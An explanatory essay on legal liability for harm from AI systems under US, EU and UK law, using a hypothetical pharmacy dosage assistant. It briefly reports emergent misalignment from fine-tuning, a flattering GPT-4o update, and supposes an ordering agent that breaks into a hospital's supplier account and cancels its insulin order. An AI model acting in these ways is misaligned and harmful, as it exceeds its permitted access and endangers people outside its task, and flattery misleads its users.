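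The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. This would end disputes about whether a chatbot is a product, but juries would still have to decide whether its design is defective. According to the summary in *Non-Product Defense Case Library*, the bill would let people sue in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties, extend liability to deployers who substantially modify a system, and prohibit unreasonable waivers of liability. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Durbin is leaving the Senate then, so someone else would have to reintroduce it with Hawley.

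### Products that behave

Mindy Duffourc, of Maastricht University, thinks the existing tests for defects are unsuited to AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), those tests assess a product's static condition, whereas products containing AI exhibit "behavior". The law can hold people and companies, but not products, to standards of behaviour through fault-based rules. Duffourc therefore proposes a new category, "risk management defects", and a uniform way to decide which digital technologies are products. Courts now disagree even about identical software, and have treated the same gambling app as a product in one state but not in another.

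A test of risk management would presumably cover how the developer identified, tested for and dealt with dangers. This would make it easier for the patient to bring a case, because they could rely on the developer's test plans and incident reports without having to show what a different model would have done. Compliance & Risks reports that some recent state proposals on AI liability take a similar approach, with presumptions based on testing, validation and risk management.

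But the proposal may make strict liability depend on whether the developer was careless. If the developer of the dosage assistant managed its risks well and a patient still received a lethal dose, a court might find no defect. The consumer-expectations test would at least let the patient's family argue that the dose itself was unacceptable. If the developer managed the risks badly, the family could often sue for negligence anyway.

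There is a good case that the present design tests are enough, at least for a model with frozen weights. Those weights don't change, and the model's tendency to give a wrong dose once in 20,000 answers is a property of them, much as brittleness is a property of glass. Juries have long judged medicines by how often they cause side effects, even when nobody can explain why a particular patient reacted badly. The calculation for the pharmacy used only rates and costs, and the jury in the Tesla case reached a verdict without a new category of defect. Lawfare likewise argues that courts can apply the fundamental principles of product liability to AI, and that the scale of the harm AI can cause is a reason to classify it as a product.

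Duffourc's criticism is stronger when a product changes after release. Florida requires a defect to have existed while the manufacturer had the product, but UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that is safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data. A plaintiff could answer, as in the robot dog example, that the capacity to learn such behaviour was there from the start. The EU has an express rule for products that keep learning.

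Unlike a car, a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers also stays in the developer's possession. The developer can monitor conversations, replace the model overnight and switch off a dangerous feature for every user at once. A court could treat each new version as a new design and apply the existing tests to it. But if the developer learns in March that version 4 encourages some users' delusions and leaves it running until June, the most serious failing is the delay. Negligence law already covers such a delay, though it might be better described as a defect in risk management than as a defect in version 4's design.

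## 2018 to 2026: Europe and Britain rewrite their liability statutes

American courts have had to apply rules that judges developed for bottles and machine tools to trained systems. Legislators in Europe and Britain have instead changed some of the rules. The simplest change was to name in advance who pays, which the British Parliament did for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, before anyone could buy one there.

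Section 2 of the Act makes a car's insurer liable if the car causes an accident while driving itself. Suppose a car turns across a cycle lane and injures a cyclist. The cyclist has to prove that the car was driving itself and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. This is true whether an engineer wrote the rule for turning or the car learned it. A court may still have to decide what "caused" means when a child runs into the road and no driver could have stopped in time.

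Once the insurer has paid, section 5 lets it recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. The software matters again at this stage, because the insurer has to prove negligence or a defect in the ordinary way. Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, inferred that the Law Commission was mainly thinking of these claims by insurers when it asked whether the 1987 Act needed a review for defective software. Bevan answered that it did. The arrangement seems sensible, because the cyclist already has the money and the difficult argument is between two companies that can afford experts.

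Parliament dealt with the criminal law in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The Act's aim is for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". If a car falls short, the regulator can fine the entity, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but loses this immunity if they fail to take over when the car asks them to with enough warning. They are still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts.

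The immunity would not have covered Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, because her car was a test vehicle that someone had to monitor constantly. But a car can be authorised only if it can drive safely without monitoring. A company therefore can't sell a car as self-driving, rely on a human to catch its mistakes and leave that human to face prosecution. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

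Both Acts build on compulsory car insurance. Nobody has to insure a chatbot, and the European Union chose a broader rule for products in general.

### Software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products marketed earlier stay under the old rules. The new Directive defines software, expressly including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install a copy or use it on a remote server. The pharmacy's online assistant is therefore clearly a product under the new rules, in both its programmed and learned versions.

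Information is not a product, however. The recitals, which explain the articles that follow them, exclude the content of media files and e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, when it held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

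A developer might argue that a wrong dose is only information too. This argument looks weak for the learned assistant, which has no stored dose separate from the software. Its tendency to produce dangerous doses is a property of the AI system, which is a product. The argument is slightly better for the programmed version, because the program works correctly and the mistake is in a table of figures, much like a misprint in a reference book. A court would probably reject it there as well, since the customer never sees the table and only uses a tool that returns doses. Still, this is one of the few points on which a defendant could benefit from the fact that a person wrote the wrong answer.

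The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a pharmacy that presents the assistant under its own name. If the developer built the assistant on another company's defective model, the patient can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A pharmacist's failure to notice the wrong dose doesn't reduce the compensation, although the patient's own carelessness may. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only its 33% share of the compensatory damages, because the jury put the rest of the blame on the driver.

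A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too. It can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. That may be easy for a garage that fitted new brakes to a car whose airbag then failed. It is much harder for a company that fine-tuned a model, because fine-tuning shifts weights that the model uses for many purposes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, also changed its answers to questions about marriage. The company would probably have to show that the original model made the same error.

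Open-source software is outside the Directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository does not in itself count as commercial. Charging for it does, and so does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a business builds a free model made by volunteers into a paid dosage assistant, the business is liable for the model's defects and the volunteers are not. This is fair to the volunteers, but many free models come from large companies that release them to attract customers for other services. Early disputes are likely to be about whether such releases are commercial.

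The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. It would therefore not cover Derek Mobley's rejected job applications or Jake Moffatt's bereavement fare, even though it now treats the software that allegedly caused the loss as a product.

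### Responsibility after the sale

The 1985 Directive treated a product as leaving its manufacturer's control when it was sold. Under the new directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, unless the defect comes from software or substantial modifications under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

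This applies to the developer that learned in March that its chatbot encouraged some users' delusions, and left it running until June. The European Parliament and Council also stated that the Directive creates no duty to issue updates. These positions are only just compatible. The developer breaks no rule of the Directive by failing to update the chatbot, but if someone is injured because the product has become unsafe, the developer can't defend itself by saying it was safe when launched.

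Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning affects a product's safety. In recital 32, the legislators wrote that a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" must still answer for the harm that results. A recital can't create a liability that the articles don't contain, and under the articles the injured person must still establish a defect, with the help of a presumption if one applies. So although the recital, read alone, would make the developer pay for every harmful surprise, the more modest reading is that a developer can't escape liability just because the behaviour was unexpected. This reading also avoids Matthias's problem of control, because it bases responsibility on the earlier decision to build a machine that can behave unexpectedly.

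The article on learning covers products that "continue to learn" after they reach the market, so a model with frozen weights falls only under the general test of defect.

The recitals treat a model that does keep learning as a new product once it has changed enough. If product safety law sets a threshold for such a change, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must create a new hazard or raise the risk, and it must not have been foreseen in the manufacturer's first risk assessment. The law then treats the product as newly marketed on the date of the change, and the ten-year period for bringing claims restarts. A chatbot launched in November 2026 that changes this much in February 2027 would presumably move from the old Directive to the new one.

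Such a change could be hard to date. Suppose the assistant's error rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 over a year, through 300 small adjustments based on customers' corrections (these figures are also invented). The risk has quadrupled, but no single adjustment made much difference. A court might choose the date when the developer's own tests should have detected the increase, which could at least be found in the records.

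### Disclosure and presumptions

An injured person must normally still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The developer has most of the evidence, so once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results, logs and the error rates of earlier versions. The developer may also have to compile a new document from its records and explain it in terms a non-specialist can follow. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

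If the developer fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product is defective. This presumption is rebuttable, so the developer can still disprove the defect. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule requiring it to keep logs, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The legislators' example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Recommending a tenfold overdose in answer to a routine question about ibuprofen looks similar, though the developer would argue that an occasional error is normal for such software and not a malfunction.

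For learned systems, the most important presumption applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect, or its causal link with the damage, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity. They add that the claimant need not explain the AI system's characteristics, or how these make the causal link harder to prove. If that explanation were required, the presumption would mainly help patients who had little need of it.

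How much this helps depends on the country's standard of proof. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that a defect is likely is a real advantage. Irish courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so if "likely" means more likely than not, an Irish patient who satisfies the second condition has already proved the defect without any presumption. To give the provision some effect in Ireland, a court would have to read "likely" as less than 50%, and the Directive sets no figure.

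Other parts of the text favour manufacturers. A better product, or a later update, doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective. A recall doesn't create a presumption of defect either, although a court must take it into account. Under this rule, OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering update to GPT-4o would have been evidence for an injured user but would not have decided the case. Without the rule, companies might hesitate to withdraw a bad model.

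Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. If a parliament is late, a patient generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company. The judge has to interpret the existing national statute in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. If the wording doesn't allow it, the patient may have to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

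### The withdrawn directive on fault

The European Commission had proposed two directives in September 2022. The second, the AI Liability Directive, applied to claims that somebody was careless rather than that a product was defective. It could have helped people recover losses that product liability excludes and sue deployers, such as a hospital that ignored a system's instructions.

It would have added two things to national law. A court could have ordered a provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, in some cases before the injured person had sued. And the court could have presumed the link between a defendant's carelessness and an AI system's output if the claimant showed that:

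- the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
- the output had caused the damage.

For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

In the pharmacy example, suppose the developer tested carelessly, but proper testing would have prevented only 30 of the 100 wrong doses. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient would probably lose on causation. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed the causal link, and the developer would have had to rebut it. A developer with reliable figures could have done so by showing that 70 of the 100 errors would have happened anyway. But often nobody has such figures, because there is no carefully tested version of the model to compare. The proposal would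 have shifted the burden of that uncertainty from the patient to the developer.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It left open whether it would try another approach. Some industry groups had argued that the new product rules made a second directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, objected that withdrawing it would leave legal uncertainty and favour large companies. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

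The product Directive gives a patient with a physical injury most of the same help, without requiring proof of carelessness, so the industry groups were right about that case. They were wrong about job applicants rejected by a hiring tool and investors who lose money on a model's advice, because these people still depend on 27 national laws, most of which have no special rules on proof for AI.

### The British proposals

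Britain left the EU before the new Directive and is deciding separately whether to change the 1987 Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) set out why it might have to. One concern was software supplied without a physical object. Another was that the Act's test for defects applies at the time of supply, so "latent defects may arise in emerging technologies for which no claims are available".

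The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals in its *Product liability* would bring British law close to the Directive in several ways. AI systems would be products, whether sold inside a machine or supplied over the internet. Online marketplaces and the British representatives of foreign manufacturers could be liable. Compensation would extend to destroyed data, and people could claim for latent harm for up to 25 years. The proposals would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms, which the Directive doesn't mention separately.

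It proposes "a clearer and more structured framework" for deciding what counts as a defect. Judges must currently consider all the circumstances, and the Commission has heard that this leaves people unsure what a court will look at. More structure could help with learned systems if it tells judges how to treat an error rate, for example whether to compare the dosage assistant's rate with a human pharmacist's or a rival product's.

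The Commission's most original proposal covers cases where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The court would presume a defect, which the producer could try to disprove. The Commission pairs this presumption with a "risk-sharing mechanism". In one possible form, the producer could accept the presumption and pay only part of the damages, so that both sides share the risk of a wrong decision.

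Suppose that the mechanism took this form and the share was 60%, with a claim worth £2 million and a trial that would cost the producer £200,000 it can't recover (all invented figures). Accepting the presumption would cost £1.2 million. If r is the producer's chance of disproving the defect at trial, the expected cost of fighting is

(1 − r) × £2,000,000 + £200,000

The two are equal when r = 0.5, so a producer with a better than even chance should fight. A producer that tested its model thoroughly and kept the results is more likely to have such a chance, which would give developers a reason to test. The incentive would disappear for small claims. If the claim is worth £50,000 and the trial still costs £200,000, the producer will pay £30,000 even if it is nearly certain that the product was safe.

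Sharing the damages would also make the outcome of a close case less extreme. An ordinary civil court awards full damages if a defect is 55% likely and nothing if it is 45% likely, although the evidence is almost the same. Many cases may fall near the 50% threshold when nobody can explain what a model did. But if the producer alone could choose to share the damages, an injured person who would have won in full at trial would lose part of the money.

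Much will also depend on how judges read the word "exceptional". Almost any large model's output is hard to explain, so a judge who compares one AI case with another may find nothing exceptional about the difficulty, while a judge who compares it with a case about a cracked bottle will find that nearly every AI claimant qualifies. The EU's word, "excessive", avoids this problem because it refers to how hard the proof is, not how rare that difficulty is.

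### Objections from both sides

Businesses could object that stricter liability would make new products more expensive to develop. The terms of reference allow for this argument by making "promoting innovation and adoption of emerging technologies" a consideration in the review. The law firm Freshfields counted this among the terms' more positive points.

This objection has some force for a general chatbot, whose developer can't easily estimate how much harm it will do and may find insurance expensive. It is weaker for a product like the dosage assistant, whose losses came to about 10 pence a question in the earlier example. British developers who sell in the EU will be subject to the Directive anyway, so keeping the 1987 Act would spare them only claims from people injured in Britain.

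The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) made a similar point from the claimants' side in an earlier consultation. It thought most manufacturers would follow EU standards because the EU market is much larger, and that two systems would burden businesses and consumers. It was disappointed that ministers had not considered collective claims. It wanted an "opt-out" procedure, like the one competition law already allows, in which one case covers everyone affected unless they choose to leave it.

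That suggestion fits learned systems well. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one flaw can injure many people in a similar way, and most of their claims may be too small to pay for an expert. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, from the think tank IPPR, argues more generally that British civil procedure "thwarts" attempts to hold technology companies to account, and blames structural barriers in the courts. None of the Law Commission's listed proposals would change this. A presumption of defect doesn't help someone who can't afford to start a case, although it may lead more lawyers to take one on.

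Pressure for reform has also come from Parliament and the Treasury. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI. In its budget of 28 October, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The EU has already answered part of that question, since weak cybersecurity can make a product defective under the Directive. The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a bill.

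### The wrong dose under three sets of rules

Suppose a pharmacy's learned assistant tells a mother to give her baby ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, and the baby suffers liver damage. The assistant runs on its developer's server in California and reached the market in January 2027.

In England, the mother's lawyer would first ask how the pharmacy supplied the assistant. The 1987 Act applies if an AI system is part of a tangible product, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains, but whether it covers pure software is one of the questions left to the Law Commission. An assistant built into a talking dispenser on the counter would be part of a product, but one on a website probably wouldn't be, so the family would have to prove negligence. A rule that imposes strict liability for a model's answer from a dispenser, but not for the same answer on a website, is hard to defend.

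Even with the dispenser, the family would need an expert to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under English procedure they could ask for the developer's documents, but the Act has no presumption to help them if the documents don't explain the error.

Suppose instead that the family lives in Lyon and France has put the Directive into its law. The website doesn't prevent a claim. The family can sue the developer, whoever imported the assistant into the EU, and the pharmacy if it put its own brand on the assistant. Software that recommends doses will often be a medical device under EU law. If the assistant is one, and it didn't meet safety rules meant to prevent this harm, the court would presume it was defective.

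If the assistant did comply, the family would ask for its test results for infants. An error rate of 1 in 2,000, ten times the overall figure, would be strong evidence of a defect, because courts must consider the particular needs of the people for whom a product is intended. The developer could not avoid liability by telling parents to check every dose, since under the Directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The causal link would be fairly easy to prove, because liver damage is a typical result of such an overdose. Once one family has proved that this version is defective, others injured by it may not have to prove it again, because a court can treat products from the same production series alike. That rule comes from cases about pacemakers, but copies of a model version are also a production series, and they are identical.

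Under the British proposals, the English family would be in nearly the same position as the French one. If the test results were missing or uninformative, either court could presume a defect. The French court would then award full compensation unless the developer disproved the defect, but the English family might get less if the risk-sharing mechanism let the developer pay only part.

All three sets of rules treat the programmed version much as they treat the learned one. The family would win more easily if the error were a misplaced decimal point, because anyone can see that the table is wrong. The presumptions mainly reduce the advantage a developer would otherwise gain from selling a product whose workings nobody can read.

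### Whether "the model learned it" is still a defence

The new Directive keeps the development-risks defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew.

This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the behaviour, so it is not enough to show that the model learned the behaviour or that nobody can explain it. A developer can discover that a model recommends dangerous doses for infants by asking it about infants, without understanding how its weights produce the answer.

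The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) suggests how courts might treat errors that a producer knows will occur but can't easily identify. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood was infected, but at first had no test that could identify the infected bags. The judge, Michael Burton, held that the development risks defence was not available once the risk was known. A developer that knows its model will sometimes produce a made-up drug dose is in much the same position. It can't tell which answers will be wrong, but it knows that some will be, and it continues to supply the product at its own risk.

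Burton also held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, partly because nobody had told patients about the risk. AI developers do tell people that their products make mistakes, so they might argue that the products are not defective. That argument would serve them better than pleading that the risk was undiscoverable.

The defence looks more promising for behaviour that surprised specialists. Suppose that a company fine-tuned a model on careless material in 2024 and it began to give some users murderous advice, before anyone had described emergent misalignment. Finding the effect would still have needed no new science. If the model had given bad answers to open questions 20% of the time, as GPT-4o did in the published experiment, the chance of seeing no bad answers in a sample of 20 would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

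Sometimes an easy test would have revealed a defect, but nobody had a reason to run it. The Directive's wording, as in 1985, favours the injured person's argument that such a defect was discoverable, while the more lenient wording of the 1987 Act gives the company a much better case that it was not. In 1997 the European Court of Justice declined to find that the British wording broke the 1985 Directive, partly because no English court had yet interpreted it in a way that conflicted with the Directive. Courts have therefore had little occasion to say how much the two tests differ.

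Some defects are too rare for any developer to find by asking random questions. Suppose a model recommends a lethal dose only when a patient mentions two particular drugs and a particular herbal tea, a combination that occurs once in 500 million questions. At 2 million questions a year, it would occur about once every 250 years on average. The defence could succeed here, unless researchers already had a way to detect such a flaw from the model's weights. The defence should cover fewer defects as methods for inspecting models improve. The patient's claim might fail even without the defence, because a tool that fails so rarely may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

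The developer's position also weakens with time, because the Directive refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". An online model stays within that control until the developer switches it off. If the assistant gives 1 wrong dose in 20,000 answers and receives about 167,000 questions in its first month, the chance that it gives no wrong doses that month is roughly 1 in 4,000. Any developer that checked the month's answers properly would have found the problem.

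A developer might claim that the word "or" means it only has to satisfy the earlier date. The recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the legislators did not intend that reading for products the manufacturer still controls. But it would be odd to hold a developer liable for an injury on the third day because of something nobody could have discovered until the thirtieth. The fairest reading is that a court should ask what anyone could have discovered by the time of the injury.

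Governments can also remove the defence. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg had done so for all products, and Spain for food and medicines. States may keep such rules if they notify the Commission. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if the rules are proportionate and serve a public interest. They must first give the Commission up to six months to comment. A state could therefore make developers of medical AI liable even for defects that nobody could have found, but it could not introduce such a rule for all products.

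The Law Commission would keep the defence in Britain and update it for digital products. Under the 1987 Act, a court judges the state of scientific knowledge at the time of supply. If that rule stays, a developer that supplied a model in 2027 could use the defence in 2030 for a defect unknown to scientists in 2027, even though it could have corrected the model overnight once they found out.

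## 2026: negligence, and agents that act without instruction

Until Parliament reforms the 1987 Act, an English patient who gets a wrong dose from a website will probably have to sue in negligence. Few such cases have been decided, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on 7 July 2026 about how English law would deal with them. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in consultation with a wider group that included Ryan Abbott, Stephen Thaler's lawyer. It covers only unintended harm.

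The statement doesn't bind any court. But English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, so this one may well influence them.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" and calls this definition "technology agnostic". The definition does not depend on whether a system was trained. B2C2's trading program, which sold ether overnight under rules that Boonen had written, seems autonomous, while a trained model that suggests a dose to a pharmacist has little autonomy because the pharmacist decides.

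The Taskforce accepts that an AI cannot be liable and that nobody can be vicariously liable for it, but a pharmacy could be vicariously liable for an employee who used the assistant carelessly.

The final version of the statement adds a second route to liability, the non-delegable duty. Some organizations, such as hospitals and employers, owe a duty of care that they cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS Trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The Trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and would have to claim a contribution from the developer, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The same would probably apply to a hospital pharmacy, but it is less clear that it would apply to a high-street pharmacy.

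In 2013 the UK Supreme Court described a non-delegable duty as a duty to see that care is taken. This is hard to apply if the developer was careful too and the tool still missed a tumour, because a court has to decide whether anyone failed to take care. It could ask whether a competent radiologist would have missed the tumour, but then it would be judging the machine as if it were a person.

### When a developer owes a duty

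The Taskforce expects the developer's duty to depend on the facts. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the Taskforce's example of software that reads medical scans. The developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make errors, and that these were likely to be hard for radiologists to spot and to cause harm. The developer of the dosage assistant fits this description fairly well, because it can measure the error rate, and a pharmacist who checks hundreds of answers a day won't catch every bad one.

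The company that trained the assistant's underlying general model has a less direct connection to the patient. It may owe a duty of care if a foreseeable use of the model causes foreseeable harm. By 2026 any such company would expect people to ask about medicines, so foreseeability isn't hard to show when the harm comes from a wrong dose. It would be harder to show if a customer had adapted the model to control a crane.

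Misuse by another person is different, because English law does not usually make one person liable for what a stranger deliberately does. One exception is when someone creates a "source of danger" that the stranger then sets off. In a 1935 case, a driver left a two-horse van unattended in a busy street, and the horses bolted when a boy threw a stone at them. A policeman was injured stopping them, and the van's owners had to pay damages. Leaving horses alone in a crowd is dangerous because they, like software agents, can act without instruction.

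According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. The developer of a general chatbot would therefore seldom be liable if someone asked it how to poison a relative. But a developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers can nearly always do something to prevent misuse, so most disputes would be about what it should have done.

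### Why more autonomy can mean more liability

The Taskforce says that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This conclusion makes sense because, although the developer has less control over each autonomous act, there may be no other person's decision between the developer and the harm. When an AI assistant sends a dose straight to a dispensing machine, for example, no pharmacist reads and approves it before it reaches the patient.

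The Taskforce expects negligence law to govern most claims that don't rest on a contract, so the claimant would usually have to show that someone was careless, even though the Taskforce's sentence, read alone, sounds like strict liability with an exception for unexpected results.

A developer could argue that the AI's own decision broke the chain of causation. In its response to the draft statement, APIL, the injury lawyers' association, warned that injured people would face a "justice gap" if the law treated what a system had learned as an intervening act. The Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. Even a child's deliberate act usually does not break the chain, because the adult was careless in leaving the child free to do it. For example, someone who leaves a loaded gun within a six-year-old's reach can't blame the child for firing it.

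The comparison seems right about causation. But a parent can rely on common knowledge about six-year-olds, while a developer may be releasing a kind of system that no one has used before. The developer therefore has to find out what the system tends to do.

The rule also gives companies a reason to keep a human nominally in charge. A developer could require the pharmacist to press "approve" 600 times a day and then argue that the pharmacist made every decision. A pharmacist who did nothing else for eight hours would have 48 seconds for each dose. A court would have to ask whether anyone could exercise real judgement in that time, or whether the pharmacist was there mainly to take the blame, as Vasquez arguably was in Tempe.

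In defamation, by contrast, the Taskforce's approach seems to reward companies for checking less. It suggests that a company publishes an AI's statement if it "participated in, or authorised" the publication. This is more likely if the company reviews the output by hand or deliberately uses an AI to publish statements to the public. A company that checks its chatbot's answers could then be liable for a false accusation when a less careful company would not be. The second factor reduces this problem for a business that publishes AI-written news, but it may not cover a private answer like the one Riehl received about Walters.

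### The exact act or the kind of harm

The Taskforce refers to "acts of the kind in question", and the result of many cases will depend on how broadly a judge describes the kind. Two British appeals from the 1960s show how much latitude judges have. In the first, from Scotland, workmen left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

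In the second case, a worker let a cover slip into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash would have been foreseeable. Instead, the cover reacted with the liquid in a way nobody then knew about. A minute or two later, the vat erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash, and the injured man lost his claim.

An ordinary wrong dose is an easy case under either decision, because the developer knows that some doses will be wrong and that a wrong dose can injure someone.

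Suppose instead that careless fine-tuning makes the assistant sometimes hostile, as in the emergent misalignment experiments, and it advises a depressed customer to swallow a whole packet. The family would cite the lamp case, because the harm is still an overdose caused by bad advice from a dosage tool. The developer would cite the vat case and argue that malicious advice is a different kind of event from a miscalculation, caused by an effect unknown at the time. The family has the better argument, because the danger of a dosage tool is that people will follow its bad advice, whatever caused the error.

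The family could still fail to prove that the developer was careless. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. This is consistent with the case of the lamp, because foreseeability matters at two stages. A court asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable when it decides how far liability extends. To decide whether the developer was careless, it asks which precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, and a reasonable developer would not guard against a failure they had no reason to suspect. But broad precautions, such as asking the fine-tuned model a few hundred open questions, can catch failures that nobody had in mind.

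Now suppose the pharmacy lets the assistant order stock and tells it to avoid running out of insulin. During a shortage, the assistant gets into a nearby hospital's account with the same wholesaler and cancels the hospital's order. A patient there goes without insulin and falls ill. Unlike a patient given the wrong dose by the pharmacy, this patient has never dealt with it. In 2023 a court might well have found such an act unforeseeable, but after the summer of 2026 a developer would find it hard to claim it had never heard of agents entering other organizations' systems to complete a task.

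### Proof when no one can explain the output

Mandagere says the Taskforce would decide whether a developer was careless by looking at the data it used and the tests it ran, so no one would have to explain the model's weights. Causation is harder to prove. In an earlier version of the pharmacy example, careful testing would have prevented only 30 of the 100 wrong doses, so the patient probably couldn't show that it would have prevented theirs.

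The Taskforce mentions several doctrines that might help, including one that lets a judge treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically if a gap in the evidence is the defendant's fault. A developer that should have kept logs but didn't would therefore start at a disadvantage. The Taskforce also thinks experiments on the system may fill some gaps, as they can with a frozen model.

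If the gap is scientific, courts might use the rule in *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, a 2002 case about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could say whose fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In a later case the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, although Parliament then reversed this for that particular cancer. If a court applied the same approach to the pharmacy, a patient with a £2 million claim would get 30% of it:

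£2,000,000 × 30/100 = £600,000

That seems fairer than nothing, but judges have treated *Fairchild* as an exception and have been reluctant to extend it. The Taskforce says only that AI's opacity "might" lead courts to approach causation differently.

Another doctrine, material contribution, helps a claimant when several defendants were careless. Suppose one firm supplied mislabelled infant doses and another fine-tuned the model at too large a step size. Neither mistake alone would have caused the overdose, but together they did. Mishcon de Reya explains that each defendant can be liable for materially contributing to the damage, even when no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. The family would still have to show that both firms breached a duty of care.

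### Liability that moves down the supply chain

The Law Commission's discussion paper of July 2025 warned of "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. The Taskforce is more confident, and sees no conceptual reason why negligence law can't deal with harm from AI. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Taskforce mostly asks whether English law can reach a predictable answer. It can, but when an AI system harms a patient and its developer was careful, the predictable answer is that nobody has to compensate the patient.

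In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, raised a different objection, that liability often falls on the wrong company. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found "far too much freedom" for large developers to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses tend to have fewer resources and are less able to find the risks.

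A contract between a developer and a hospital doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue either of them, but it can determine who ultimately bears the cost. After compensating the patient, the Taskforce's NHS Trust will want a contribution from the developer, but the statute on contribution lets companies exclude the right to one by contract. Courts can refuse to enforce some unreasonable terms. If they enforce this exclusion, the hospital pays in full for a fault in a model that it could neither inspect nor correct. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, makes the same complaint about American developers and the small firms that build on their models.

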